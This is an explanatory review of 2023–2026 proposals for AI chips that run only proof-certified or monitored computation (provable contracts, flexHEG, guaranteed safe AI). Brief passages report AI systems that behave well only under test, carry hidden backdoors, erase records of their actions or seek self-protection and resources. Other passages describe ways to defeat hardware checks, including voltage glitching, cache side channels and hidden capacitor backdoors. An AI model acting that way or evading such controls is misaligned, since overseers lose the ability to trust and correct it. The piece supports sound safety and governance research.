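# Proposals for AI chips that run only certified computation, 2023 to 2026

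## What it means for a chip to demand a proof

Proof-gated compute is computing hardware that runs a program only after checking a formal proof that the program meets a stated rule. The proposals mostly concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. In the simplest version, a GPU receives a program, a rule and a proof. A small program called a proof checker examines the proof and accepts it only if every step is valid. The GPU runs the program if the checker accepts the proof and stays idle otherwise.

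In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that the GPUs that run advanced AI require a proof. This was one use of what they call provable contracts, secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows a physical action. A later family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), keeps the on-chip check but mostly drops the proof.

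### A rule, a proof and a checker

The rule has to be a specification, meaning a rule written precisely enough for a machine to decide whether a proof establishes it. "Do no harm" does not qualify. "Never write outside the buffer" does, once somebody has stated where the buffer begins and ends. (A buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for a program's data. A write past its end can corrupt whatever lies next to it, and attackers exploit such errors.) Take a buffer of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, and a loop that sets each cell to zero:

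```
i = 0
while i < 8:
    buffer[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that every write goes to a cell numbered from 0 to 7. For a loop this simple, one test run would settle the matter, because the loop does the same thing every time. Most programs depend on their input, and no one can test every input; a proof covers all runs at once. For a loop it usually needs a helping statement, a loop invariant, that holds each time the program arrives at the test in the second line. Here the invariant is that i is a whole number and at least 0. The proof then has three steps:

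1. On the first arrival i is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds and the program passes the test, then i is at least 0 and less than 8. The write therefore lands in a cell from 0 to 7.
3. Adding 1 to such an i gives a whole number from 1 to 8, so the invariant holds on the next arrival too.

The first and third steps show that the invariant holds in every round, and the second shows that every write is within bounds. To check the proof, a machine only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule of logic or arithmetic. If the programmer mistakenly types `i <= 8`, the second step would have to derive "at most 7" from "at most 8". No rule allows that, so the checker rejects the proof. The rejection is correct, because the ninth round would write to cell 8.

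The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. For example, a program proven never to write outside its buffer can still delete the wrong files.

Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. If each position offered only two choices, there would be about a million candidates of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40. Finding a proof means searching through these candidates, while checking one means reading a single string. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in machine-readable form, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. They want AI to do the searching, helped by breaking large proofs into parts. Two separate searches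 of length 20 cover about two million candidates instead of a trillion. People would then need to understand only the specification and the checker, even if the proof were unreadable. A proof about a large program could be very long, however, and so take a long time to check even in linear time. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that the operating system can remember which proofs it has already checked, so it needs to do the check only once per program.

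### Proof-carrying code

The mechanism is much older than its application to AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a specification. They wanted to let an operating system's kernel, the core with full access to the machine, run code from an untrusted application. The kernel publishes its safety policy, and the programmer compiles the code and attaches a proof. The kernel then computes from the code a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. A programmer therefore cannot substitute a valid proof about some other program. If an attacker alters the code in transit, the formula will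 almost always change and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code still obeys the policy.

They tried this on four packet filters, short routines of 8 to 47 instructions that select the network traffic an application should receive. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 1 to 3 milliseconds, thousands of times less. The filters then ran with no further safety checks, about ten times faster than under the interpreter that operating systems used at the time. For one filter, the time saved matched the time spent on checking after about 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on their network.

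The gap between finding a proof and checking it has been measured, though for very small programs and simple rules about memory. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula thought it unlikely that this way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that build the proof while they translate the program.

### Proof, signature or monitoring

Instead of a proof, a chip could require a cryptographic signature before it runs a job. Signatures are already widely used to control what code a device runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that devices with Secure Boot run firmware (the low-level code that operates the hardware) only if the manufacturer has signed it. A signature shows who approved the code but not what the code does, so the user has to trust the signer to be competent, to be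 honest and to keep the signing key secret. Necula considered this reliance on personal authority weak because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Its large practical advantage is that an authority can sign any program, including one whose safety nobody knows how to specify.

A proof removes the need to trust the program's author, but not the need to trust the checker, the specification and the match between the mathematics and the machine. Necula and Lee proved their filters safe on an abstract machine, a simplified description of a real processor that leaves out its timing, its cache and its handling of interrupts. The result applies to a physical chip only as far as the chip behaves as described. Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this limit and list a workable theory of "provably compliant hardware" among the problems still to solve.

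The remaining option is monitoring, in which logic on the device inspects the job and applies the rule itself. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes an auxiliary processor that instructions must pass through before they reach the main chip. It could, for instance, calculate in advance the maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit used to measure the size of a training run) in a planned computation. Petrie and Aarne also list memory contents, network traffic and power consumption as things to measure while the job runs. Monitoring is much easier to apply to ordinary AI software because the developer need not produce a proof, but the user has to trust that the measurements are genuine and that the checking code evaluates them correctly.

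The buffer loop shows how the three schemes differ. Under a signature scheme, an engineer at the manufacturer reads the loop, finds it harmless and signs it. Under monitoring, the device compares every write with the limits of the buffer and stops the faulty version at its ninth round. Under a proof scheme, the device rejects the faulty version before the first write and runs the correct version without monitoring it. Monitoring also slows programs. The packet filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than versions to which Necula and Lee had added run-time checks on memory use.

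Real designs mix these methods. A provable contract may check signatures as well as proofs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the flexHEG design, in which an auxiliary processor monitors the jobs. Any change to the processor's firmware, and so to the rules, needs signatures from an agreed number of authorised parties. The design still depends on trust, but spreads it over several signers.

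### Attestation and tamper protection

Whichever method a chip uses, it sits in a building that belongs to the party being checked. Outsiders need a way to learn what the chip did, and some assurance that nobody has opened it.

Attestation, which serves the first need, is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own state or what it has run. The device signs a record with a private key held in protected memory, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that device and has not been changed since. Petrie and Aarne describe schemes in which processors use internal keys to sign a record of the software and data loaded for a training run, so that an auditor can later compare it with the developer's logs. Attestation alone does not stop a developer from running a forbidden job, but the developer will then lack a clean record to show. For this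 reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, in which a chip's user demonstrates something to others, from rules that the device itself enforces.

Tamper protection meets the second need. Attackers have beaten Secure Boot by replacing the firmware and then disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected device accept the false firmware. The mathematics of a proof would not protect a proof checker from the same attack. Engineers therefore put sensitive chips in secure enclosures, which are either tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure, like a seal, shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive enclosure contains sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose resistance changes when pierced, and responds to interference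 by erasing the keys or disabling the chip.

Whether a chip needs tamper evidence or a tamper-responsive enclosure depends on what its owner is promising. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for claims about past use, because an owner could hardly interfere with many devices without inspectors noticing. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because the owner could otherwise break the seals openly and carry on computing. They concede that states can probably defeat even today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

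David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, also regards the physical side as more doubtful. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) cited a US defence research project of 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, but called it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack. Formal proof would help make the security system's software trustworthy, which is a much smaller demand than requiring a proof for every job the chip runs.

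### Why AI chips

Such proposals focus on AI chips because training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the supply chain that makes them is highly concentrated. Petrie and colleagues called the chips "a natural node for AI governance" for these reasons in their 2024 interim report. A change at a few firms would reach most of the relevant hardware, whereas algorithms and data can be copied easily. The number of chips needed also helps with security, since a developer who wanted to cheat on a large scale would have to defeat the safeguards on many devices and keep all of it hidden.

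Inside one country, a regulator could instead ask cloud companies to report what their customers run. Rival states have no intermediary that they would all trust to see their AI programmes so closely, and Petrie and Aarne want to fill that role with a chip whose design everyone can inspect. However, Petrie and colleagues accept in their 2025 overview that determined actors will always find some computing power outside such a system.

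### The documents and the people who link them

An argument from principle can show what would follow if the necessary parts existed, and a research framework or design study can show how those parts would fit together. Whether a device works, and whether it withstands an attacker, only demonstrations and attempts to break it can show. The main proposals, in order of date, are arguments, frameworks and designs:

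- September 2023: Tegmark and Omohundro publish the case for provable contracts and for GPUs that refuse code without a proof.
- May 2024: Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research framework that seeks quantified safety guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.
- August 2024: the flexHEG memo and the interim report describe a tamper-protected chip with updateable rules.
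- April to June 2025: a three-part flexHEG report, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), widens the concept. The first two parts are an overview and a study of technical options. The third, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, appeared online in June.

Dalrymple is connected to all of the proposals. In the 2023 paper, Omohundro thanks Dalrymple for discussions. Dalrymple is the first-named author of the 2024 framework, with equal credit to the Oxford researcher Joar Skalse, and Petrie and colleagues credit Dalrymple with the original flexHEG concept. Tegmark and Omohundro are co-authors of the framework, which cites their 2023 paper as a central example of the approach. Nora Ammann worked on the framework, the interim report and the 2025 overview. Because the proposals come from one overlapping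 group of people, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

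## The 2023 argument for provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro describe *Provably Safe Systems* as a manifesto. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology. Omohundro heads Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. They built no device and ran no experiment. They argue that people could control artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches human thinking across most tasks) if certain parts existed, and they end with a list of unsolved problems.

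Tegmark and Omohundro first argue that the usual approach, training a model to behave well, is weak. Companies tune their models on human preferences, but the paper cites a theoretical result that a model stays open to adversarial prompts if the tuning only weakens unwanted behaviour without removing it. Anyone with a copy of the model can also change it. Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, and within a week somebody had leaked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. They therefore want safeguards outside the model, in the machines it needs to run and act.

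### The parts of the scheme

The paper defines five main terms:

- A provably compliant system is one that provably meets a formal specification. It can be hardware, software, a social institution or a combination.
- Proof-carrying code is compliant software that also supplies the proof.
- Provably compliant hardware is a device whose operation a provable contract governs. Examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that refuses to fly into buildings and a GPU that refuses to run code without a proof.
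- A provable contract is the secure hardware that checks an action before allowing it.
- A provable meta-contract does the same for the creation and alteration of other contracts. It might lay down a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to respect local law. At the highest level it might encode basic human values.

The word "contract" comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that make a payment once its conditions are met. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from payments to physical actions. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, whereas breaking an ordinary contract only risks a lawsuit. They compare the guarantees to laws of physics, but the comparison holds only if the device that checks the proofs works correctly and nobody can bypass it.

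### One program on a compliant GPU

Suppose a company wants to run a program that plans routes for delivery drones, and the rule is that no route may enter a listed no-fly zone. Under the scheme, the program would reach the GPU like this:

1. An AI system, probably a neural network, learns how to plan good routes.
2. People write the specification, and AI helps them to spot omissions. The chip's own rules set the minimum, with stricter rules for riskier programs.
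3. AI writes the program and the proof together, which is often easier than proving something about a finished program.
4. The company submits both to the GPU, where a provable contract runs the proof checker.
5. If the proof fails, or proves something other than the required rule, the GPU does not run the program.
6. If the proof passes, the GPU runs the program.

If the company later changes the program, the new version needs a new proof. This may take little work, because a large program usually divides into functions that have their own proofs. AI can do most of the labour, but Tegmark and Omohundro insist that people control the specification and that AI never write the checker.

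The proof covers only the routes the program produces. If the list of no-fly zones omits an airport, a route over the airport still complies. The GPU also does not control the drone, which would need its own contract.

### Gates against an engineered virus

Tegmark and Omohundro use a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, to show how several such gates would work together. In it, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a deadly virus and the steps for making it. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, releases the virus over a populated area from AI-controlled drones, and spreads its message through AI-run social media accounts.

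Provable contracts would block every stage. The design AI would produce only designs proven safe for humans. Data-centre GPUs would run only certified programs, and chip plants would not sell GPUs that failed to check for certification. The DNA synthesiser would not operate and the drones would not fly without proofs of safety. The bots would fail a test of humanness.

Some of these rules can be stated much more precisely than others. "Synthesise only sequences on an approved list" is already a specification. Nobody can state "safe for humans" as precisely, because there is no formal model of the human body from which to prove that a new molecule does no harm. The GPU's rule, "certified safe", has no definite meaning until somebody decides what the certificate covers. That is easy for the route planner but harder for a general assistant that answers questions about biology, because the rule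 would have to separate vaccine research from weapons research. Separately, the gate at the chip plant does not affect GPUs that people already own.

The paper's first priorities for protection are nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Control of the chip sector could also be used to limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses.

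### Programs without neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the certified programs will not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They think the inner workings of a language model are "far too messy" to verify easily. They want neural networks to do the learning and ordinary code to carry out the tasks afterwards.

They expect no loss of performance, because they think the strength of a neural network lies in how it learns. During training, a computer can calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust the weight accordingly. Python programs cannot be improved this way, so finding a good one means searching an exponentially large set of separate candidates. After training, the network no longer has this advantage, and is one parallel way of carrying out an algorithm that conventional software could carry out about as efficiently.

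One way to get the code is to have a language model write it directly, much as a physicist can write down the laws of motion without knowing how the brain predicts the flight of a ball. The paper concedes that an AI may need to reach human level before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and that this may be too late. The other way is to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. A second AI would examine the first one's weights and rewrite the algorithms it found as verifiable code.

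In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk given in December 2023, Tegmark described a small success with the second method. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and they used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition has a short, familiar algorithm, and nobody knows whether a language model's ability to summarise a novel has one too. Tegmark hopes that most of a large model's parameters store facts, which would leave a much smaller set of algorithms to prove things about.

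A GPU that required proofs of good behaviour would not run today's language models. It would not run the networks expected to discover the algorithms either, even though those networks also need GPUs. Perhaps the chip could allow a network to train in a sealed environment, given a proof about the seal instead of the network. The paper's phrase about specifications that match the risk is compatible with this, but the paper does not develop the idea.

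### Licensing software like drugs

Tegmark and Omohundro model their policy proposal on drug approval, which requires a biotech company to satisfy government-appointed experts that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it. They want the same requirement for potentially harmful AI, enforced through hardware. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would be legally required to ensure that it ran only code with a proof of compliance. They expect this requirement to draw industry money into safety research, as drug regulation drew it into clinical trials. The standard would have to be global, and they do not explain how rival states would be brought to adopt it.

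Drug regulators, however, approve drugs that harm some patients, provided that trials show how often. In the December talk, Tegmark moved closer to that practice by proposing to make AGI illegal if it lacked at least "quantitative safety bounds". A limit on the probability of harm is a weaker requirement than a proof that harm is impossible, and the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI adopted the weaker one.

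The paper also lists some simpler uses of compliant hardware. Programs could carry an expiry date, which a clock on the chip would enforce ("mortal AI"), or run only in permitted places, which a location sensor would confirm ("geofenced AI"). A chip could require a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, an idea the authors credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could then slow an AI system by issuing fewer tokens, or stop it by issuing none. These checks need no proof about what the program does, and they resemble the later flexHEG designs more than the main proposal does.

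### The "only path" argument

So far the paper describes something that would be useful if it worked. Its subtitle, *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, makes a much larger claim. With the unstated second step filled in, the argument of Tegmark and Omohundro runs like this:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the famous incompleteness theorem), any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
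2. If a safety property has no proof, it is therefore false in at least one model.
3. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states, so a missing proof means that there is a way to violate the property.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way and, if it is malicious or serves a malicious person, will exploit it.
5. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.
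6. People also need to have the proof and check it, because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence but cannot prove a falsehood.

The first two steps are sound. The theorem is a standard result, and the second step restates it. The trouble begins with the third.

### Finite machines and very long proofs

The third step is correct for a single finite machine with a complete description, and it does not need Gödel's theorem. A checker can start from the machine's first state, follow every possible input, and list each state the machine can reach. The list must end because the machine has finitely many states. Any forbidden state on the list is a real violation, and if there are none, the list proves that the machine is safe.

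Such a list is usually far too long to write down. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. For 300 bits that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has 640 billion bits. A proof can be much shorter than the list, as a loop invariant shows, but no theorem guarantees a short proof for every safe machine. Most computer scientists expect that some safe machines have none, because otherwise the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few researchers believe. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) similarly argues that the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable in principle but can be intractable in practice.

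A chip can check only proofs that someone can find and send to it. The lack of a usable proof does not show a violation, since a proof may exist but be too long to use.

Software makers might want to certify a program once for finite machines of any size, but finiteness makes this harder. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which Gumbau Mezquita applies to AI safety, implies that no proof system can prove exactly the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gödel's completeness theorem avoids this problem only because it concerns statements that hold in all structures, including infinite ones. The third step therefore cannot use Gödel's theorem to guarantee a proof of every statement that holds on all finite machines.

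Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can build an AGI that is both fully general and verifiably safe. That conclusion is broader than needed to judge the 2023 scheme. The impossibility results concern an algorithm that would correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, and a proof-gated chip does not need one. It runs only programs that come with a proof, so it blocks many safe programs along with the unsafe ones, which makes it less useful. If a program rewrites itself, the new version cannot keep running without its own proof.

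### The chip and its description

In logic, a model is any structure that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms describe a chip, every imaginable machine that fits the description is a model. If no proof exists that the chip follows the rule, some machine that fits the description breaks it, but that machine may not be the one in the data centre.

If the engineers' description of the loop that fills an eight-cell buffer omits the first line, which sets i to 0, it also fits a machine on which i starts at −5 and the first write lands outside the buffer. Safety therefore cannot be proved from that description. On the real chip i always starts at 0, so no adversary, however intelligent, can find a violation. Adding an axiom that i starts at 0 fixes the description.

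Some safe programs have no safety proof that the checker could accept. One example is a program that searches through every possible proof from the checker's own axioms and writes outside its buffer if it finds a proof that 0 equals 1. If the axioms are consistent, that never happens and the program is safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms that include arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so the checker will never receive a proof that the program is safe. The completeness theorem still holds, because the axioms also have "non-standard" models with extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models an extra number encodes a proof that 0 equals 1. No computer could count that far, and a real machine would run out of memory first, which leads back to the finite case and its very long proofs.

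In a 2024 comment on Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro made the stronger claim that the completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that holds for a system. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees proofs only of properties that hold in every model of the axioms. A property can hold for one actual system without meeting that condition.

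### Violations that nobody can find

The fourth step assumes that if a violation exists, a powerful enough AI may well find it. Cryptography relies on violations being too hard to find, even though they exist. A digital signature is a string of limited length, so somebody could eventually forge one by trying every string, and no proof can rule this out. Cryptographers accept this because the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. They typically prove that any much faster method of forgery would also solve a mathematical problem that they believe to be hard.

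Tegmark and Omohundro present theoretical cryptography as the example to follow, and their provable contracts may check signatures. But a signature check is unsafe by the standard of the third step. A defender needs violations to be too hard to find, which is a weaker condition than that none exist. Proof can help establish this weaker condition, but only together with assumptions that nobody has proved.

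### Proofs about models, attacks on devices

Even a valid proof holds only for the machine it describes, as with Necula and Lee's packet filters. Ten years before the paper with Tegmark, Omohundro (2013) warned in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* that a system with a motive to escape its constraints would look for states in which the description is wrong. Omohundro's example was an attack in which one virtual machine stole a decryption key from another on the same computer by observing the processor's instruction cache, which the formal model of the cipher left out. Omohundro also wrote that physical systems "can only be constrained probabilistically", since a cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory.

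The 2023 paper also describes research showing that a manufacturer could hide a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which opens a backdoor when it is full. A valid proof about the chip's intended logic would miss this backdoor.

The main text's claim that a breach is "provably physically impossible" is therefore stronger than what Omohundro claimed in 2013. Tegmark and Omohundro are more careful in the appendix, where they write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation and that a key challenge is to bound the error of the approximation. A proof combined with such a bound would give a probability of failure under stated assumptions. That could be extremely valuable, but it would be the same kind of evidence as other engineering evidence.

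The paper's conclusion also changes between sections. The abstract calls proof the only path that guarantees safe AGI, which is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means mathematical certainty. The section on the argument says that the approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. That would follow only if every defence short of certainty were likely to fail, which the argument from Gödel does not establish. The remaining argument is that software nobody has proved correct often has holes, and capable attackers are good at finding them. This is a strong practical reason to prove as much as possible, but it does not make proof the only path.

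### Replies and unsolved problems

Tegmark and Omohundro answer several objections in advance. They argue that tests and evaluations are not enough because they can reveal problems but never show that there are none. Some may object that nobody could prove anything about such complex systems, and they reply that a powerful AI will find the proofs. This helps where a short proof exists, which is more likely for code designed with a proof in mind than for a trained network. Others may object that full automation will take decades, and they point out that most researchers recently thought GPT-4's abilities were decades away. AI has become much better at proofs since 2023.

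Finally, they address the objection that nobody can yet specify rules such as "don't harm humans". They reply that rules that are much easier to specify, such as one that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, would already bring large gains. That is a good reason to start the work, but it does not support the larger claim, because a GPU that enforces only easy rules will run a harmful program that obeys them.

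The appendix describes the remaining work. The software items include fully automatic verification, a large library of programs with specifications and proofs, and methods for proving that the probability of an unwanted outcome is below a set limit. For interpretability, the appendix calls for test networks with known answers, such as a network trained to sort lists, from which researchers must recover the sorting algorithm. It also calls for sensors that can be trusted even when someone tampers with their signal, and for governance rules that withstand regulatory capture by companies.

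The most important item for proof-gated chips is a formal model of tamper detection, since the authors say the system's security depends on the hardware that checks proofs. Tamper detection was a research problem in 2023. The authors want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. The device might carry sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, with a precise contract for when to warn the network and when to erase its secrets. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device. They also recognize that an attacker who only wants to disable a chip can make it self-destruct by deliberately setting off its sensors.

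### Where the idea came from

Omohundro had been working towards the scheme for more than a decade. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) propose building limited systems with provable safety properties on ordinary hardware, then using them to help design better hardware for their successors. The slides also note that hardware at the time was not designed for accurate formal modelling. His journal paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) justifies this caution by arguing that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves unless their designers take great care, and that existing computers would be vulnerable to them.

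In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) wanted to start by proving modest constraints: that a system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions and limit its self-improvement. Each generation of provably safe systems would then help to build a more powerful one and prove it safe. He compared the method to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden frame until the last stone is in place. He accepted that catching dangerous systems early might require pervasive surveillance, and hoped that AI could restrict the surveillance to precisely defined behaviour.

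The idea of using contracts came from a separate line of work. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, called smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems. For example, they would require self-driving cars to obey traffic rules and automated markets to collect the right taxes. The article did not propose a chip that requires a proof. The 2023 paper combined the contracts with the earlier work on proofs and proposed building both into hardware.

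The "only path" claim is older than the argument from Gödel. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, reasoned that developers should have a very convincing argument for safety before they deploy an advanced system, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. This version is about what people are entitled to believe, so the logical problems with models and finite machines do not affect it. Its weak point is the step from "very convincing" to "rigorously correct", because evidence can be very convincing without being a proof. Most aircraft passengers, for example, are right to be convinced by tests, calculations and accident records.

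### From the chip to the action

After 2023 the authors continued to argue for proofs but wrote less about GPUs that run only certified code. The idea still appeared in August 2024 in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). The post sketched a hopeful future in which AI first replaces the world's flawed software with proven versions and then designs secure chips, and manufacturers finally change GPUs to execute only constrained models. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected hardware to take much longer than software. They suggested starting with small projects, such as tamper-evident sensors and a mechanical lock proven impossible to pick. In the comments on the post, Omohundro wrote that provable infrastructure might one day put an absolute limit on the world's total computing power.

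By 2025 the proposed point of control had changed. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro begins with liability law, which lets victims sue a company whose product harms them. The essay argues that this will fail for AGI, because a capable system can erase the records of what it did, hide where it came from and plan around the rules. Small models make enforcement harder because they run on ordinary computers and phones that nobody tracks. Omohundro concludes that people with such devices will be able to run any model they like, but adds that the harm generally comes from what a model does in the world.

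In the essay, a provable contract controls whether an AI's proposed actions are carried out. The AI submits each action with a proof that it meets the contract. The contract, written in a formal language such as Lean, carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Because long proofs could slow this down, Omohundro suggests zero-knowledge proof systems, which can compress a proof into a short certificate and hide the prover's secrets. The design allows the AI to be untrustworthy and to run on untrusted hardware in an untrusted country.

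Under the 2023 rule, the drone company has to prove that its planner will never produce a forbidden route. With a gatekeeper, it has to prove only that today's route avoids the forbidden zones, which is much easier, and the planner can be an ordinary neural network. The idea was not entirely new, since the 2023 paper had already said that even inscrutable AI systems could supply proofs for their recommended actions. But a gatekeeper controls only what passes through it, so it may not stop a model that writes malware on a private computer or talks a person into doing something harmful.

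Tegmark's emphasis moved towards software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that companies should not deploy their most powerful networks at all, but should use them to produce verified code, which he calls "vericoding". When people supplied only the specification, AI produced code with a valid proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. The talk did not mention chips, but it lasted only a few minutes, so the omission may mean little.

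Both authors still rely on people to write the specification and on a small program to check the proof, and neither has offered a formal definition of harm. Omohundro also writes that the machines that check and use the results must be secure, even if no others are, and that a device is much harder to protect when the adversary physically possesses it. The essay cites the guards and fences that keep outsiders away from large data centres as some reassurance, but they do not restrain the owner.

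## Guaranteed safe AI and the place of hardware in it

In May 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro published a broader and more cautious version of their argument with fifteen other researchers. The paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of research plans that includes the 2023 proposal for provable contracts. The co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification. The paper grew out of the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple realised how similar their plans were.

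Like the 2023 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of tests. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Whoever trains a model can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. They would rather treat AI the way engineers came to treat bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Similarly, a regulator could limit how often an AI system may cause serious harm, and the developer would have to show that the system stays below that limit.

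### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. It should cover every effect that matters for safety and, if possible, err on the side of caution.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
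- The verifier produces a certificate, open to outside checks, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose one of the drone company's routes runs beside a no-fly zone for ten minutes. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of entering the zone. According to the world model, the chance of a gust strong enough to blow the drone across the boundary is at most 1 in 100,000 in any given minute. The verifier proves that, in the model, only such a gust can take the drone into the zone. The chance of entering it over the ten minutes is therefore at most 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the specification allows.

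The model may be wrong, however. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model fails with a probability of at most ε at each step, it holds for all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the engineers put ε at 1 in 10,000 per minute. The model then holds for the whole ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.999, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that it fails and anything may happen. Together the two risks come to about 0.0011, so the flight slightly exceeds its limit even though the proof is valid. Most of that risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Halving the time beside the zone would halve the total and bring the flight within the limit.

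The value of ε cannot be proved, so engineers have to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide when someone is looking for the moments when the model fails. In the comments on his August 2024 post with Goldhaber, Omohundro wrote that ordinary probabilities are good enough for events an adversary cannot influence, but that an adversary may be able to interfere at a deeper level of physics, for example by tampering with the manufacture of steel beams whose strength engineers take for granted. An AI chip is exposed to this kind of interference when it is held by the party it is supposed to restrain.

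The appendix to the framework paper defines the scheme in general terms. A policy π is how the AI chooses actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which in the example is the probability of entering the zone. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

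The world model returns a set of distributions because nobody can give reliable odds for some things, such as what a person will do. It can instead list the ways the person might behave, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

### Scales that run from testing to proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
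|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | An automated search for inputs that make the system fail (4) | A proof concise enough for people to read and check (10) |

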